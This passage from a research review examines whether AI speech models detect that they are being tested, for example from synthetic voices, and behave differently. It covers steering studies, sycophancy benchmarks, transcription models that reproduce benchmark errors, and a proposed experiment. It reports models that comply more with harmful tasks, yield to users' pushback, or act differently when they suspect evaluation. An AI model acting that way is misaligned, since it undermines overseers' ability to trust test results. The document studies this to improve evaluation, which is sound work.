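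Describing the situation as hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. This increase looks more like the second kind of distortion, in which a model behaves worse because the situation doesn't seem real.

Steering changes a model without changing the prompt. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations associated with an idea, then add or remove it. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a probe to separate passages of reasoning in which a model mentioned being tested from passages in which it didn't, then used the probe to edit the model's weights. Before the edit, QwQ-32B mentioned being tested in 22.9% of a sample of HarmBench responses. Steering raised this to 54.7% in one direction and lowered it to zero in the other.

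Abdelnabi and Salem then asked three models to do 150 harmful tasks with a document-writing tool. Each task had one version with a real name and one with an invented name. For example, one task was to forge an academic transcript from either Stanford University or "Test University". The table shows how often the models complied, in percent.

| Model | Version of the task | No steering | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
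|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Hypothetical | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Hypothetical | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Hypothetical | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, more test awareness led to more harmful compliance. Qwen3's compliance roughly doubled when Abdelnabi and Salem suppressed its test awareness, which raises the opposite concern. But increasing that awareness also raised compliance slightly, which we wouldn't expect if steering only made Qwen3 more or less suspicious of being tested.

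All three models complied more with the hypothetical tasks even without steering. This may not be a reaction to a test, since forging a transcript from an invented university does less harm than forging one from a real university. Steering had no significant effect on whether the models complied with HarmBench requests. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the model judging the answers may have missed partial refusals.

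Nayan and colleagues also found the less familiar pattern when they steered Llama-3.1-8B. Steering it towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed more often, and steering it towards "deployment" made them succeed less often, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect, so the change wasn't just the result of disturbing the model.

Other steering experiments suggest the opposite. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues recount that steering the model to act as if it were deployed made it do this less. This shows that steering can reverse a learned difference in behaviour, but the researchers had trained that difference into the model themselves.

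Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The cards report that altering internal directions linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour.

### What steering may change besides awareness

A direction associated with tests may also contain something that directly makes a model refuse. Removing the direction would then reduce refusals even if the model's suspicion of a test had no effect on its behaviour.

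In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at the level they usually had outside such sentences almost eliminated mentions of tests. Holding more neurons also clearly reduced refusals.

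Refusals fell even among responses that had never mentioned a test. When Feng and colleagues held 30,000 neurons in place, the refusal rate for these responses fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. It was 54.5% when they did the same to random neurons. The loss of remarks about tests therefore couldn't explain the whole effect.

To isolate the direct effect on refusal, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment but kept the part of the neurons' output that pointed towards refusal. They then divided the fall in refusals into three parts:

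- The loss of written remarks about tests explained 4% to 10%, and the uncertainty ranges for these estimates include zero.
- The direct effect on refusal explained 48% to 57%.
- Weaker unspoken awareness, together with any other internal changes, explained the remaining 39% to 47%.

About half of the apparent effect of awareness in QwQ-32B was a direct effect on refusal. The last part could reflect unspoken awareness, but the experiment only sets an upper limit on how much does.

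Suppressing test awareness made QwQ-32B refuse less in this study, but Abdelnabi and Salem found that it made the same model comply less. The two studies used different tasks and methods, and either difference could explain the conflict. Given these results, it would be unwise to assume that a model will look safer when it recognises a test.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being evaluated had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. They also cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which similar changes altered how often models took covert actions. Given these findings and the results of *Value Leakage*, it is reasonable to check for an effect in each model and task rather than assume one.

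### What carries over to speech

The language model inside a speech model may have learned from text to recognise tests before it processed any audio. Heidari and colleagues found that two Olmo models could tell tests from ordinary use before they were trained as assistants, and became better at it when trained on example conversations. A speech model may therefore recognise a test from the same words when they are spoken, provided that it connects what it learned from text to the audio.

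Some text cues would be weaker in speech. A listener can hear a list of answer options but not the layout of a page, and testers often rewrite prompts to make them easier to read aloud. The short harmful requests in spoken safety tests have little benchmark formatting even in writing. Neither of Devbunova's probes labelled any prompt from AdvBench, the source of VoiceBench's safety prompts, as a test.

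That would leave more room for a voice to add evidence. But the probes came from one small model, and larger models can be much more likely to call a prompt a test when asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled at least 90% of the prompts from StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, as tests, whichever question Li and colleagues asked it. A model like that may already be able to recognise the test from the words alone.

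The text studies don't show that any model links a synthetic voice with testing. A direction found in a model's activations using written prompts might not respond to voice quality at all. Even if it did, we could not predict whether the model would refuse more or less, because refusals have risen in some text models and fallen in others of similar size and origin.

Written reasoning may also be of little help in studying a voice model that answers immediately. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, that models without a reasoning stage mentioned evaluations less than 1% of the time. But those models didn't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being evaluated. If a voice model never mentions a test, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one.

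## The same requests spoken by people and by synthetic voices

Researchers can test whether a synthetic voice changes how a speech model behaves by having people and TTS software say the same words to it. In the few matched comparisons, models behaved much the same with both. But these comparisons cover maths questions and judgements about tone of voice, not deception or refusals of harmful requests, and the clearest of them could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Some transcription models do behave differently when audio sounds like a familiar benchmark, but they seem to have memorised the benchmark's recordings rather than recognised a test.

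### Maths questions in one synthetic and three human voices

The check on TTS in *Hearing is Believing?* comes closest to the experiment that the hypothesis needs. It uses SYAUDIO, a benchmark for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A typical trial works like this:

1. The model hears a question and picks one of four answers.
2. The user pushes back, for instance by rejecting the answer outright or by suggesting a different one.
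3. The model answers again.

SYAUDIO has two scores. The Misleading Susceptibility Score (MSS) is the percentage of initially correct answers that the model changes. The Correction Receptiveness Score (CRS) is the percentage of initially wrong answers that it replaces with the correct one. A good model has a low MSS and a high CRS.

For the check, three people each recorded the same 100 maths questions. Two models, GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview from OpenAI and Qwen2-Audio, then answered these recordings and a TTS version. The results, in percent, were:

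| Model | Voice | First answer correct | MSS | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | TTS | 95 | 2.11 | 40.00 |
| | Speaker 1 | 95 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| | Speaker 2 | 95 | 1.05 | 40.00 |
| | Speaker 3 | 97 | 2.06 | 33.33 |
| Qwen2-Audio | TTS | 47 | 70.21 | 23.53 |
| | Speaker 1 | 49 | 66.53 | 25.49 |
| | Speaker 2 | 51 | 73.14 | 36.17 |
| | Speaker 3 | 47 | 70.43 | 27.45 |

Qwen2-Audio gave up about 70% of its correct answers with both synthetic and human voices. Its MSS was 70.21 for TTS and averaged 70.03 for the three people. Its CRS was 23.53 for TTS, lower than for any of the people, who averaged 29.70. But the people's scores spanned almost 11 points, so a six-point gap is not unusual.

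Qwen2-Audio's MSS was no lower with the TTS voice than with human voices, and its CRS was no higher. We would expect both differences if the model treated the TTS voice as a sign of a test and behaved better as a result.

Some of the percentages are based on very few answers. GPT-4o-mini got only three to five questions wrong at first, so a CRS of 40 means it corrected two of five wrong answers, and 33.33 means it corrected one of three. Its MSS values correspond to zero, one or two changed answers. With the TTS voice, it changed two answers out of 95, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 7%.

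Six of Qwen2-Audio's eight scores have a different problem. They don't match any whole number of answers, given how many questions the model first got right. With Speaker 1, for example, it first got 49 right. Changing 32 of those answers would give an MSS of 65.31, and changing 33 would give 67.35, but the reported score is 66.53. The researchers may have dropped some answers or averaged several runs, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

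They also don't specify which kind of pushback they used, or whether it was written or spoken. In the main experiments, Qwen2-Audio gave up between 37% and 46% of its correct maths answers after written pushback, and between 69% and 82% after spoken pushback. Its scores in the table look like those for spoken pushback, while GPT-4o-mini's look like those for written pushback.

The three people recorded only the questions, so any spoken pushback was presumably synthetic in every condition. The experiment therefore didn't compare human and synthetic voices during pushback, where the voice might matter most. The table below shows the average MSS on maths and moral questions when all speech was generated by text-to-speech.

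| Model | Both written | Only pushback spoken | Only question spoken | Both spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.76 | 42.42 | 45.09 | 80.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 5.64 | 4.08 | 20.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.79 | 7.24 | 6.41 | 23.88 |

All three models gave in far more often when both the question and the pushback were spoken. *Hearing is Believing?* suggests that models may treat artefacts of the spoken instructions as a cue to agree with the user, and that they may lose track of a question more easily when they have only heard it. Human recordings of the pushback would help to separate these explanations, because an effect caused by synthesis should shrink when a person speaks. These models looked worse with TTS than with text, which isn't what we'd expect from a model that behaves better when a synthetic voice makes it suspect a test.

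### What 100 questions can rule out

Suppose a model changes 40 answers out of 100 with a TTS voice and 40 out of 100 with a human voice. Both percentages are subject to chance. The standard error of each is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 6.9 points. A 95% confidence interval is ±1.96 standard errors, so the true difference could be as large as 14 points in either direction.

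Qwen2-Audio's scores are based on only about 50 answers per voice. If we compare the TTS voice with all three people together, the same kind of calculation gives a margin of about 15 points for the MSS. For the CRS, the true score could be anywhere from 20 points lower to 7 points higher with TTS than with people.

These calculations treat all the answers as independent. Comparing the answers question by question would be more precise, because it would cancel out some of the differences in difficulty, but the published totals don't allow it.

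A realistic effect could be much smaller than these margins. As in the text studies, it would equal the increase in suspicion multiplied by the difference in behaviour. If a synthetic voice made Qwen2-Audio suspect a test in an extra 10% of conversations, and the model gave in 30 percentage points less often when suspicious, its MSS would fall by three points. An experiment of this size would almost certainly miss a drop that small.

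The voice also added little evidence of a test, because a school maths problem with four answer options and an instruction to choose one letter looks like a test whoever reads it out. If the wording already leads a model to treat the question as a test, a human voice probably won't change that, and the model would behave the same in both conditions. Qwen2-Audio may not have been able to tell the voices apart anyway, since it did no better than guessing when asked whether speech was real or fake.

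Differences in delivery could hide a small effect or be mistaken for one. *Hearing is Believing?* changed the speed of the spoken pushback and measured both models under 24 combinations of dataset and type of pushback. The MSS fell by an average of 4.8 points at half speed and rose by 1.7 points at one and a half times normal speed. If the speed of the question has a similar effect, people who read more slowly than the TTS system would make a model look less sycophantic, even if nothing else about their voices affected it. Background noise from a café or a forest had no consistent effect.

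### Tone of voice from actors and from TTS

Developers also use speech models to judge the replies of other voice assistants. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether these judges take the user's tone into account. In the simpler of their two main tasks, a judge hears one sentence and chooses which of two replies suits the speaker's emotion. TTS software spoke each of 189 sentences with two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness, producing 378 clips. The words are the same in both versions, so only the tone can reveal the right reply.

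Miller and colleagues then replaced the TTS clips with actors' recordings from the collection that had supplied the sentences. For every clip, they recorded whether the judge could name the emotion, whether it chose the right reply when told the emotion in writing, and whether it chose the right reply from the audio. Clips fell into the eight possible combinations of success and failure in very similar proportions for human and synthetic speech, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for every judge tested.

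A rank correlation compares only the order of the shares. Suppose a judge succeeded at all three parts on 40% of the synthetic clips and 50% of the human ones. If the other seven shares were smaller and in the same order for both kinds of clip, the rank correlation would be 1 despite the ten-point difference. Miller and colleagues also plotted the human shares against the synthetic ones and found a slope close to 1, which makes such a large difference less likely. But the shares could still differ by a few points, and similar shares don't show that a judge gave the same answers to the same sentences.

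A more basic reason for caution is that the judges barely used tone of voice. Even when told to pay attention to emotion, the best of the 11 judges, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the right reply for only 65.3% of the synthetic clips. The others scored between about 47% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Five people who tried a sample of the same task scored between 62% and 100%. A judge that makes little use of how a sentence sounds is unlikely to answer differently when an actor replaces the TTS voice.

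Miller and colleagues' reason for turning to TTS supports this reading. The actors had often failed to convey an unambiguous emotion. If the judges had relied heavily on tone, the clearer synthetic emotions should have helped them, and the results for the two kinds of speech should have differed more.

### Refusals

OpenAI has compared refusals across voices, but not between human and synthetic speech. For the GPT-4o system card, it tested three of its own system voices and 27 voice samples from a varied group of speakers, and didn't find that the model's behaviour depended on the voice. But Voice Engine, OpenAI's text-to-speech system, generated the test audio for all 30. If synthetic speech had raised GPT-4o's refusal rate by the same amount for every voice, the comparison would not have detected it.

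The test does provide some evidence about whether GPT-4o treats speakers differently because of their accent or sex, as far as Voice Engine reproduces them. OpenAI's later GPT-Live scores don't isolate the effect of the voice either, because the user prompts and the synthetic prompts contain different requests.

In benchmarks that contain both human and synthetic speech, other factors can vary along with the voice. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 speech models on spoken conversation, mostly in Chinese. It used existing recordings of emotional speech to test whether a model replies with empathy, but synthetic speech for the Chinese versions of its factual questions. A difference between a model's scores on these tasks could come from the voice or from the task.

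None of these studies tests a model on the same harmful requests in human and synthetic speech, or compares how often it deceives each kind of speaker. The maths results are a poor substitute, because a model that learned to refuse from TTS audio might refuse synthetic voices more reliably (see the section on training data), and that wouldn't affect whether its answer to a maths problem changes with the voice.

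### Sounds that models recognise but don't act on

One reason to expect only small effects from a synthetic voice is that speech models often fail to act on much more obvious sounds. *TELEVAL* inserts coughs, sneezes, laughter and throat clearing into users' questions. A good reply answers the question and takes account of the sound, perhaps by suggesting that someone with a cough drink water. Kimi-Audio scored highest on this task, with 9.19 out of 100, and the other 11 models all scored below 3.

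Models also use words more than tone. In a test of empathy, every model scored higher when the user's words partly revealed their emotion than when it had to rely mainly on the voice. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 43.48 in the first case and 18.88 in the second.

Failure to recognize the cues doesn't fully explain these results. Three of the models classified such cues fairly well when Li and colleagues explicitly asked them to, but did much worse when they had to use the cues in a reply. Sometimes a model described the sound instead of responding to it. In one example, Kimi-Audio identified a sneeze but neither answered the user's question nor said anything suitable about the sneeze. The researchers found this kind of failure in 10 of the 28 Kimi-Audio replies they checked for this task.

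Miller and colleagues found a similar gap in their judges. Among the clips for which Gemini 3 Pro had named the emotion correctly and chosen the right reply when told the emotion in writing, it still chose the wrong reply from the audio 26% of the time. It had the necessary abilities but didn't reliably combine them.

The judges from Google's Gemini family did much better when they could compare two clips. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0% when it was given both versions of a sentence and had to match them to the two replies, and 65.3% when it was given only one. Gemini 3.5 Flash could also compare clips when it distinguished cloned voices from real ones in *Beyond the Benchmark*.

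Models often fail to act on a sneeze or a sad voice, so it seems less likely that they act on the faint traces of a TTS system. But these tests are fairly demanding, because to reply well to a cough, a model has to notice it, work out what it implies and find something suitable to say. A sound can also affect a model's output without any of these steps. For example, models became slightly more sycophantic when the speaker talked faster, although the speed of someone's speech doesn't change the right answer to a maths problem.

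### Transcription models and familiar recordings

The clearest example of audio triggering test-specific behaviour comes from speech recognition. Ayllon and colleagues examined 11 transcription models from a public leaderboard, using VoxPopuli, a collection of recordings from the European Parliament. The leaderboard scores models by comparing their output with VoxPopuli's reference transcripts, some of which are wrong. Where a transcript is wrong, a model scores higher by repeating the mistake than by transcribing the recording accurately.

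To find the mistakes, Ayllon and colleagues compared the references with the output of a panel of models, then had people confirm the errors. They used four tests to look for models that had adapted to the benchmark:

- **Wrong references:** They checked whether a model reproduced an incorrect transcript even though the recording contained different words.
- **Missing words:** They silenced names and numbers that a model shouldn't be able to guess, and checked whether it wrote them anyway.
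- **Spelling:** They checked whether a model followed the benchmark's choice between spellings that sound identical, such as "Mr." and "mister", more often than chance.
- **Synthetic voices:** They took passages where models had repeated a wrong transcript, and had TTS software speak the correct words in a generic voice and in one matched to the original speaker.

Most of the models, including several of the leaderboard's top performers, showed signs of adapting to the benchmark in at least one test. The tests didn't all identify the same models, which suggests that models adapt in more than one way.

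Ayllon and colleagues interpret the spelling results as evidence that a model can identify which benchmark a recording comes from and apply that benchmark's conventions. But a model might do this from the words alone, since people in a parliament use distinctive language. It could also have learned that formal speech usually goes with certain spellings.

The synthetic voices rule out this kind of explanation because the words stay the same. If a model transcribes the generic voice correctly but repeats the old mistake with the matched voice, something about the sound must be responsible. The matched voice controls for the possibility that the generic voice helped only because it was clearer than the original recording. Ayllon and colleagues report that the benchmark-specific behaviour largely disappeared with the generic voice. They don't give figures for each model, so it is hard to judge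 how common or strong the effect was.

These results show that a model's output can depend on how the test audio sounds, but not that models associate synthetic speech with testing, since both voices came from TTS. If anything, the pattern was the reverse, because the models transcribed the generic voice normally, and that voice is more typical of TTS test prompts. They departed from normal transcription when the audio resembled particular recordings, probably ones in their training data.

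Memorisation is enough to explain this. A model trained on a speaker's recordings with faulty transcripts can learn to produce those transcripts when given similar audio. It would do so even if nobody had ever used the recordings as a test, and it doesn't need to represent being evaluated. Three of the four links are present, since the audio contains a trace, the model registers it and its behaviour changes, but the association with testing is missing.

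Memorisation and evaluation awareness should also affect behaviour on a new benchmark differently. A model that had memorised VoxPopuli should behave normally on recordings of new speakers, because it would have nothing to recall. A model that recognised tests in general should still change its behaviour if the new benchmark had the usual signs of a test.

For a safety test, though, the two could have much the same effect. A model might refuse more reliably when it hears the TTS voice used in its safety training, and asking it whether it suspected a test wouldn't reveal this.

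It is uncertain whether conversational models would pick up such a habit as easily. A transcription model can associate one recording with one exact text, but a conversational model would have to associate a voice it had heard in many different requests with a general tendency to refuse.

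## How the hypothesis could be tested, and what testers can change

To test every step of the hypothesis, researchers would need to play a model the same requests in human and synthetic speech, then measure separately whether it suspects a test and whether it behaves differently. The experiment proposed below combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have run it. It would need roughly 500 to 3,000 recorded requests, or only a few hours of audio. In the meantime, testers can report whose voices they use and repeat part of a test with human speakers.

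### Four versions of every request

Each request would come in four versions with identical words:

1. a recording of a person
2. the same recording after a vocoder or neural codec has rebuilt it
3. TTS in a clone of the same person's voice
4. the bare transcript

The vocoder works from the spectrum of the real recording, so the rebuilt version keeps the person's delivery and almost the same timing, but adds artefacts of synthesis. Wang and Yamagishi (2022), in *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, used this method, known as copy-synthesis, to train anti-spoofing detectors. The artefacts seem to have a lot in common with those of ordinary synthetic speech. On ASVspoof 2019 clips with the silence trimmed, a detector trained on rebuilt recordings had an equal error rate of 9.5%, compared with 15.6% for one trained on the challenge's own synthetic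 speech.

If a model responds to the rebuilt recording as it does to TTS, it is probably reacting to artefacts. If it responds as it does to the original recording, the delivery or the breathing is a more likely cue. Its response to the transcript shows how strongly the words alone suggest a test. If it treats TTS and the transcript alike but responds differently to people, it may just be less used to human speech.

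Cloning the speaker keeps age, sex and accent roughly the same across the versions. For *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings to see how well TTS can replace real speech in tests of speech recognition. They cloned each speaker from a different recording than the one being copied, so the clone couldn't imitate the original's delivery.

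Their results also show why one TTS engine isn't enough. Speech recognisers' word error rate was 10.2 percentage points lower on clones from VoxCPM2 than on the real recordings, but half a point higher on clones from XTTS-v2. Researchers testing for suspicion should use at least three engines and attribute any effect that appears with only one to that engine.

### Matching everything except the voice

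The versions should have the same silences, loudness, sampling rate and recording channel. Wang and Yamagishi advise against changing the sampling rate when rebuilding a recording, because the vocoder may add artefacts that ordinary TTS lacks. To match the channel, Tuncer and colleagues adjusted the balance of frequencies, added background noise from the quietest parts of the real recording, matched the loudness and compressed the result as an MP3.

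Matching can go too far because a clone already picks up some of the channel from the recording it imitates. Adding the channel again made the XTTS-v2 clones harder to recognise than the real speech. Researchers could check the matching with a small classifier given only the length of the silences, the loudness and the noise level, and the matching has failed if the classifier can tell the versions apart.

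It's probably better not to force the speaking rate. When Tuncer and colleagues did so, the error rate rose to 13.5 points above the rate for real speech, perhaps because the engine's speed control damaged the audio. It's safer to transcribe every version and drop any request that the model mishears in any of them.

A test of a spoken assistant shows that using identical words doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between TTS and human speech. *VoxMind* (2026) gave the assistant 150 requests that required it to use software tools. On one measure, the assistant scored 93.33% with TTS and 86.00% with human speech. On another, it scored 67.33% with TTS and 60.67% with human speech. But the speakers deliberately stuttered in 20 recordings and hesitated in 20 more, and another 20 had background noise. If the assistant handled the 90 normal recordings as well as it handled TTS, a score of 75% on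 the other 60 would explain the whole gap on the first measure. For the proposed experiment, the TTS versions should include every "um" and restart in the human recordings.

### Requests that leave some doubt

Researchers should also vary the wording. A test-like version of a request could be one sentence with no context, as in many benchmarks, and an ordinary version could have the same aim but add the background a real caller might give. Devbunova did this with written prompts, varying purpose and format independently and matching the lengths of the main groups. Small leftovers from rewriting can distort the result. Before she removed pre-filled answers from the rewritten prompts, her probe labelled 55% to 70% of one set as tests, compared with about 95% afterwards.

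A synthetic voice can change a model's estimate that it is being tested most when the words leave the model unsure. Suppose the voice makes the odds of a test 20 times higher. A model that starts at a probability of 98% would move only to 99.9%, while one that starts at 5% would move to 51%. Researchers could use the transcripts to find requests that arouse a little suspicion, and concentrate on those.

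Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart. *SARSteer* pairs a question about making a fake bank statement with one about obtaining an official statement. Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses more of everything would look safer. In *SARSteer*, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of harmful requests and 21.6% of harmless ones. A defensive instruction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 90.0%, but also raised the rate for harmless ones to 63.6%.

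### Measuring suspicion and behaviour separately

Researchers would measure suspicion by asking the model whether the request came from a test. They should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because the question could change how the model behaves. The method of Li and colleagues would work, with questions chosen separately for each model. Three of the 20 questions in their pool don't mention evaluation, and one of these asks whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally. The copy should stop before the model's reply, since the writing style of replies affected judgements in their study.

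In another session, the researchers would ask the model whether the voice is synthetic. Ayllon and colleagues argue that audio models should show they can hear a property before anyone relies on them to judge it. The same check is useful here because if a model can't distinguish the voices at all, we learn little about whether it would act on the difference.

With open models, researchers can use a linear probe to look for suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's output. They could build the probe from the paired prompts of Heidari and colleagues, and have people read the pairs aloud to check that it also works on speech. A probe trained on synthetic test prompts and human conversations would learn to recognise the voice instead of the suspicion. Training it on every combination of voice and purpose, much as Devbunova did with format, would avoid this.

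The main measure of behaviour would be how often the model refuses harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. A simple measure of deception is whether the model admits a mistake it has just made. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures task success on 278 customer service tasks by checking whether the assistant leaves the database in the right state. Testers could not record a simulated caller's later words in advance, because those words depend on the assistant's answers, so the matched comparison would have to use tasks that a caller can set out in one opening request.

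Whoever grades the replies should see only their text, without knowing which version of the request the model received.

### Does "synthetic" overlap with "test"?

Suppose the probe has given us a direction *t* in the model's activations, scaled to length 1, that points from ordinary use towards testing. We can find a direction for the voice by subtracting the activations for each human recording from those for its cloned version, then averaging over all requests. Call the result *s*. The overlap between the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

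cos θ = (*s* · *t*) ÷ |*s*|

A cosine of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are the same. The audio vectors that Voxtral-mini passes to its language model have 3,072 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.2 would be far from chance if real activations were spread evenly in all directions. They aren't, so a better comparison would use directions for other properties of the audio, such as an elderly voice or a noisy line. If those overlap with *t* just as much, the overlap isn't specific to synthetic speech.

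The product *s* · *t* equals the average change in the "test" score when a clone replaces a person, so researchers can compare it with the change when test-like wording replaces ordinary wording. If the wording moves the score by 10 units and the voice moves it by 1, the voice has a tenth of the wording's effect.

Researchers would need to steer the model to show that it acts on an overlap. They could first remove *t* from its activations and check whether it still behaves differently with human and synthetic speech. If the difference disappears, it probably depends on suspicion of a test. If it remains, the model is more likely to be reacting to the audio.

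Researchers could then split *s* into a part along *t* and a part at right angles to it, and add each part separately to the activations for human recordings. If the right-angled part alone makes the model behave as it does with TTS, the model can react to the voice without any increase in the "test" score at that layer. The voice might still raise the score at later layers, so the researchers should run the probe there too.

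The relevant measure in each case is the gap in refusals between the two voices. Feng and colleagues found that suppressing test-related activity in a text model also reduced refusals directly. If this direct effect is equal for both voices, the gap will stay the same, unless refusals fall to almost zero, in which case the gap will close whatever caused it.

Steering may not work well in speech models. *SARSteer* failed to increase refusals in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio with directions taken from pairs of spoken requests, but succeeded with a direction taken from written refusals, which is a reason to build *t* from text first. *AOR-Bench* (2026) steered three open audio models to stop them refusing harmless requests, but this could also reduce their refusals of harmful ones. Too much steering breaks a model. Heidari and colleagues got empty replies from Qwen3-32B at some settings. They scaled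 the steering to the typical size of the activations and increased it in small steps, which would be sensible here too.

Researchers can't steer closed models, but they could give them an innocent explanation for the voice, such as an instruction that the user speaks through a communication device. This should reduce the gap if suspicion causes it, but do little if the model is reacting to unfamiliar audio. All versions need the same instruction, because Nayan and colleagues found that merely emphasising that a situation is real can make models more cautious.

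### A model that is known to have the problem

If the experiment finds nothing, the effect may not exist or the method may be too weak to detect it. A positive control, here a model trained to have the problem, helps distinguish the two. Training such a model should be feasible, because Weizman and colleagues taught Voxtral to separate human from synthetic speech by training only a small share of its weights.

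It would be better to check the experiment on two trained models than on one. The first would learn to refuse more often when it hears a synthetic voice, from training that never mentions testing. The second would learn from invented documents that testers use synthetic voices, and then learn to behave more cautiously when it believes it is being tested. The experiment should show that both models' behavior changes, but that suspicion of being tested causes the change only in the second.

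Results from the text model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark tests with a section sign suggest that the second speech model would take some care to build. The text model never added the sign to its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests unless the instructions identified it as a member of the fictional family in its training documents. Even when they did, steering it towards "evaluation" made the sign appear in only 40.8% of answers, less than half the rate when the instructions said that it was being evaluated. Written instructions could therefore manipulate suspicion more effectively than steering.

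The trained effect should also be small. An experiment that detects a model refusing 90% of requests from synthetic voices and 10% from people might still miss a smaller, more realistic difference. Researchers could weaken the training until the gap is about five percentage points, then check whether the experiment still detects it. The training clips should come from different speakers and TTS engines than the test clips.

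### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a model refuses 35% of a set of requests from people and 40% from synthetic voices. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, with different requests for each voice, the number needed per voice is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the squared difference. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many requests.

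Pairing reduces the number needed because some requests are much easier to refuse than others. When the two voices make different requests, one may get more of the easy ones by luck. Giving both voices the same requests prevents this, and only the requests with different outcomes then count towards the result. The table shows how many pairs would be needed to detect the same five-point difference.

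| Refused only with TTS | Refused only with human speech | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | 1,470 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 6% | 1% | 220 |

The first row shows what we would expect if a model's two answers to the same request were unrelated, in which case pairing doesn't help. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the outcome can change even when the same clip is replayed. Researchers should play some clips twice to measure how often this happens, and average several replies to each version.

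Testing whether the voice matters more with one kind of wording than the other takes about twice as many requests, because the researchers must compare two differences, each with its own error. The required number of requests also almost doubles if each person reads 50 of them and 2% of the variation in the voice's effect is due to the speaker (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). Having 50 people read ten requests each would be much better than having ten people read 50 each.

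With 470 requests, two wordings, three cloning engines and five replies to each version, the experiment would produce 28,200 replies, or twice that if each request also had a harmless twin. Testers would be wise to choose one main comparison in advance, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests from people and from clones, because some of the many other comparisons will show differences by chance.

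### Reading the results

The table gives the most likely explanation for each of the main patterns.

| Suspicion of a test | Behaviour | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both voices | Same for both voices | The voice has little effect on this model |
| Higher with TTS | Same for both voices | The model links the voice with testing but doesn't act on it |
| Same for both voices | Differs, even on harmless requests | The model handles one kind of audio less well |
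| Same for both voices | Only refusals of harmful requests differ | The model learned its refusals mainly from one kind of voice |
| Higher with TTS | Differs, but not after removing *t* | The model acts on its suspicion |
| Higher with TTS | Differs, even after removing *t* | The voice affects suspicion and behaviour separately |

The first pattern would be reassuring only if the experiment had found the effect in the trained models. Even then, it would limit how large the effect could be rather than prove that there is none. If outcomes differed within 15% of 470 pairs, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way.

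In the fourth pattern, the model might still suspect a test without saying so. A rise in the probe's "test" score would suggest this, but Donnelly and colleagues found that existing probes do not reliably show what a model has recognised in a particular conversation. We should be less confident in this explanation than in the third, which predicts easily checked errors on ordinary questions.

The fifth pattern would be the best evidence for the hypothesis, especially if giving the model an innocent explanation for the voice also narrowed the gap. It would still be weak evidence about other models, since steering has changed the behaviour of different text models in opposite directions.

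Testers could easily add a fifth version that uses a stock voice from a well-known benchmark. If the effect appeared only with that voice, this would suggest that the model had learned to recognise it. Testers could then keep using TTS with a different voice.

### Reporting voices and checking a subset

Testers can make improvements without waiting for this experiment. The easiest is to report how many speakers were human, which TTS engines and voices supplied the rest, how the testers processed the clips, and whether the model received the sound or only a transcript. OpenAI's description of its GPT-Live tests, for example, leaves open whether the model heard the users' recordings. These details let readers judge whether a familiar voice or an unusual channel could have affected a score, though reporting them doesn't make the score more accurate. Tuncer and colleagues propose a similar reporting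 checklist for speech recognition tests.

A human-speech subset is the most useful check for its cost. Chen and colleagues found it too expensive to record thousands of instructions for VoiceBench, but 470 five-second requests are only about 40 minutes of audio. Testers can also use the subset to correct the score from the full test:

corrected score = synthetic score on the full set + (human score − synthetic score on the subset)

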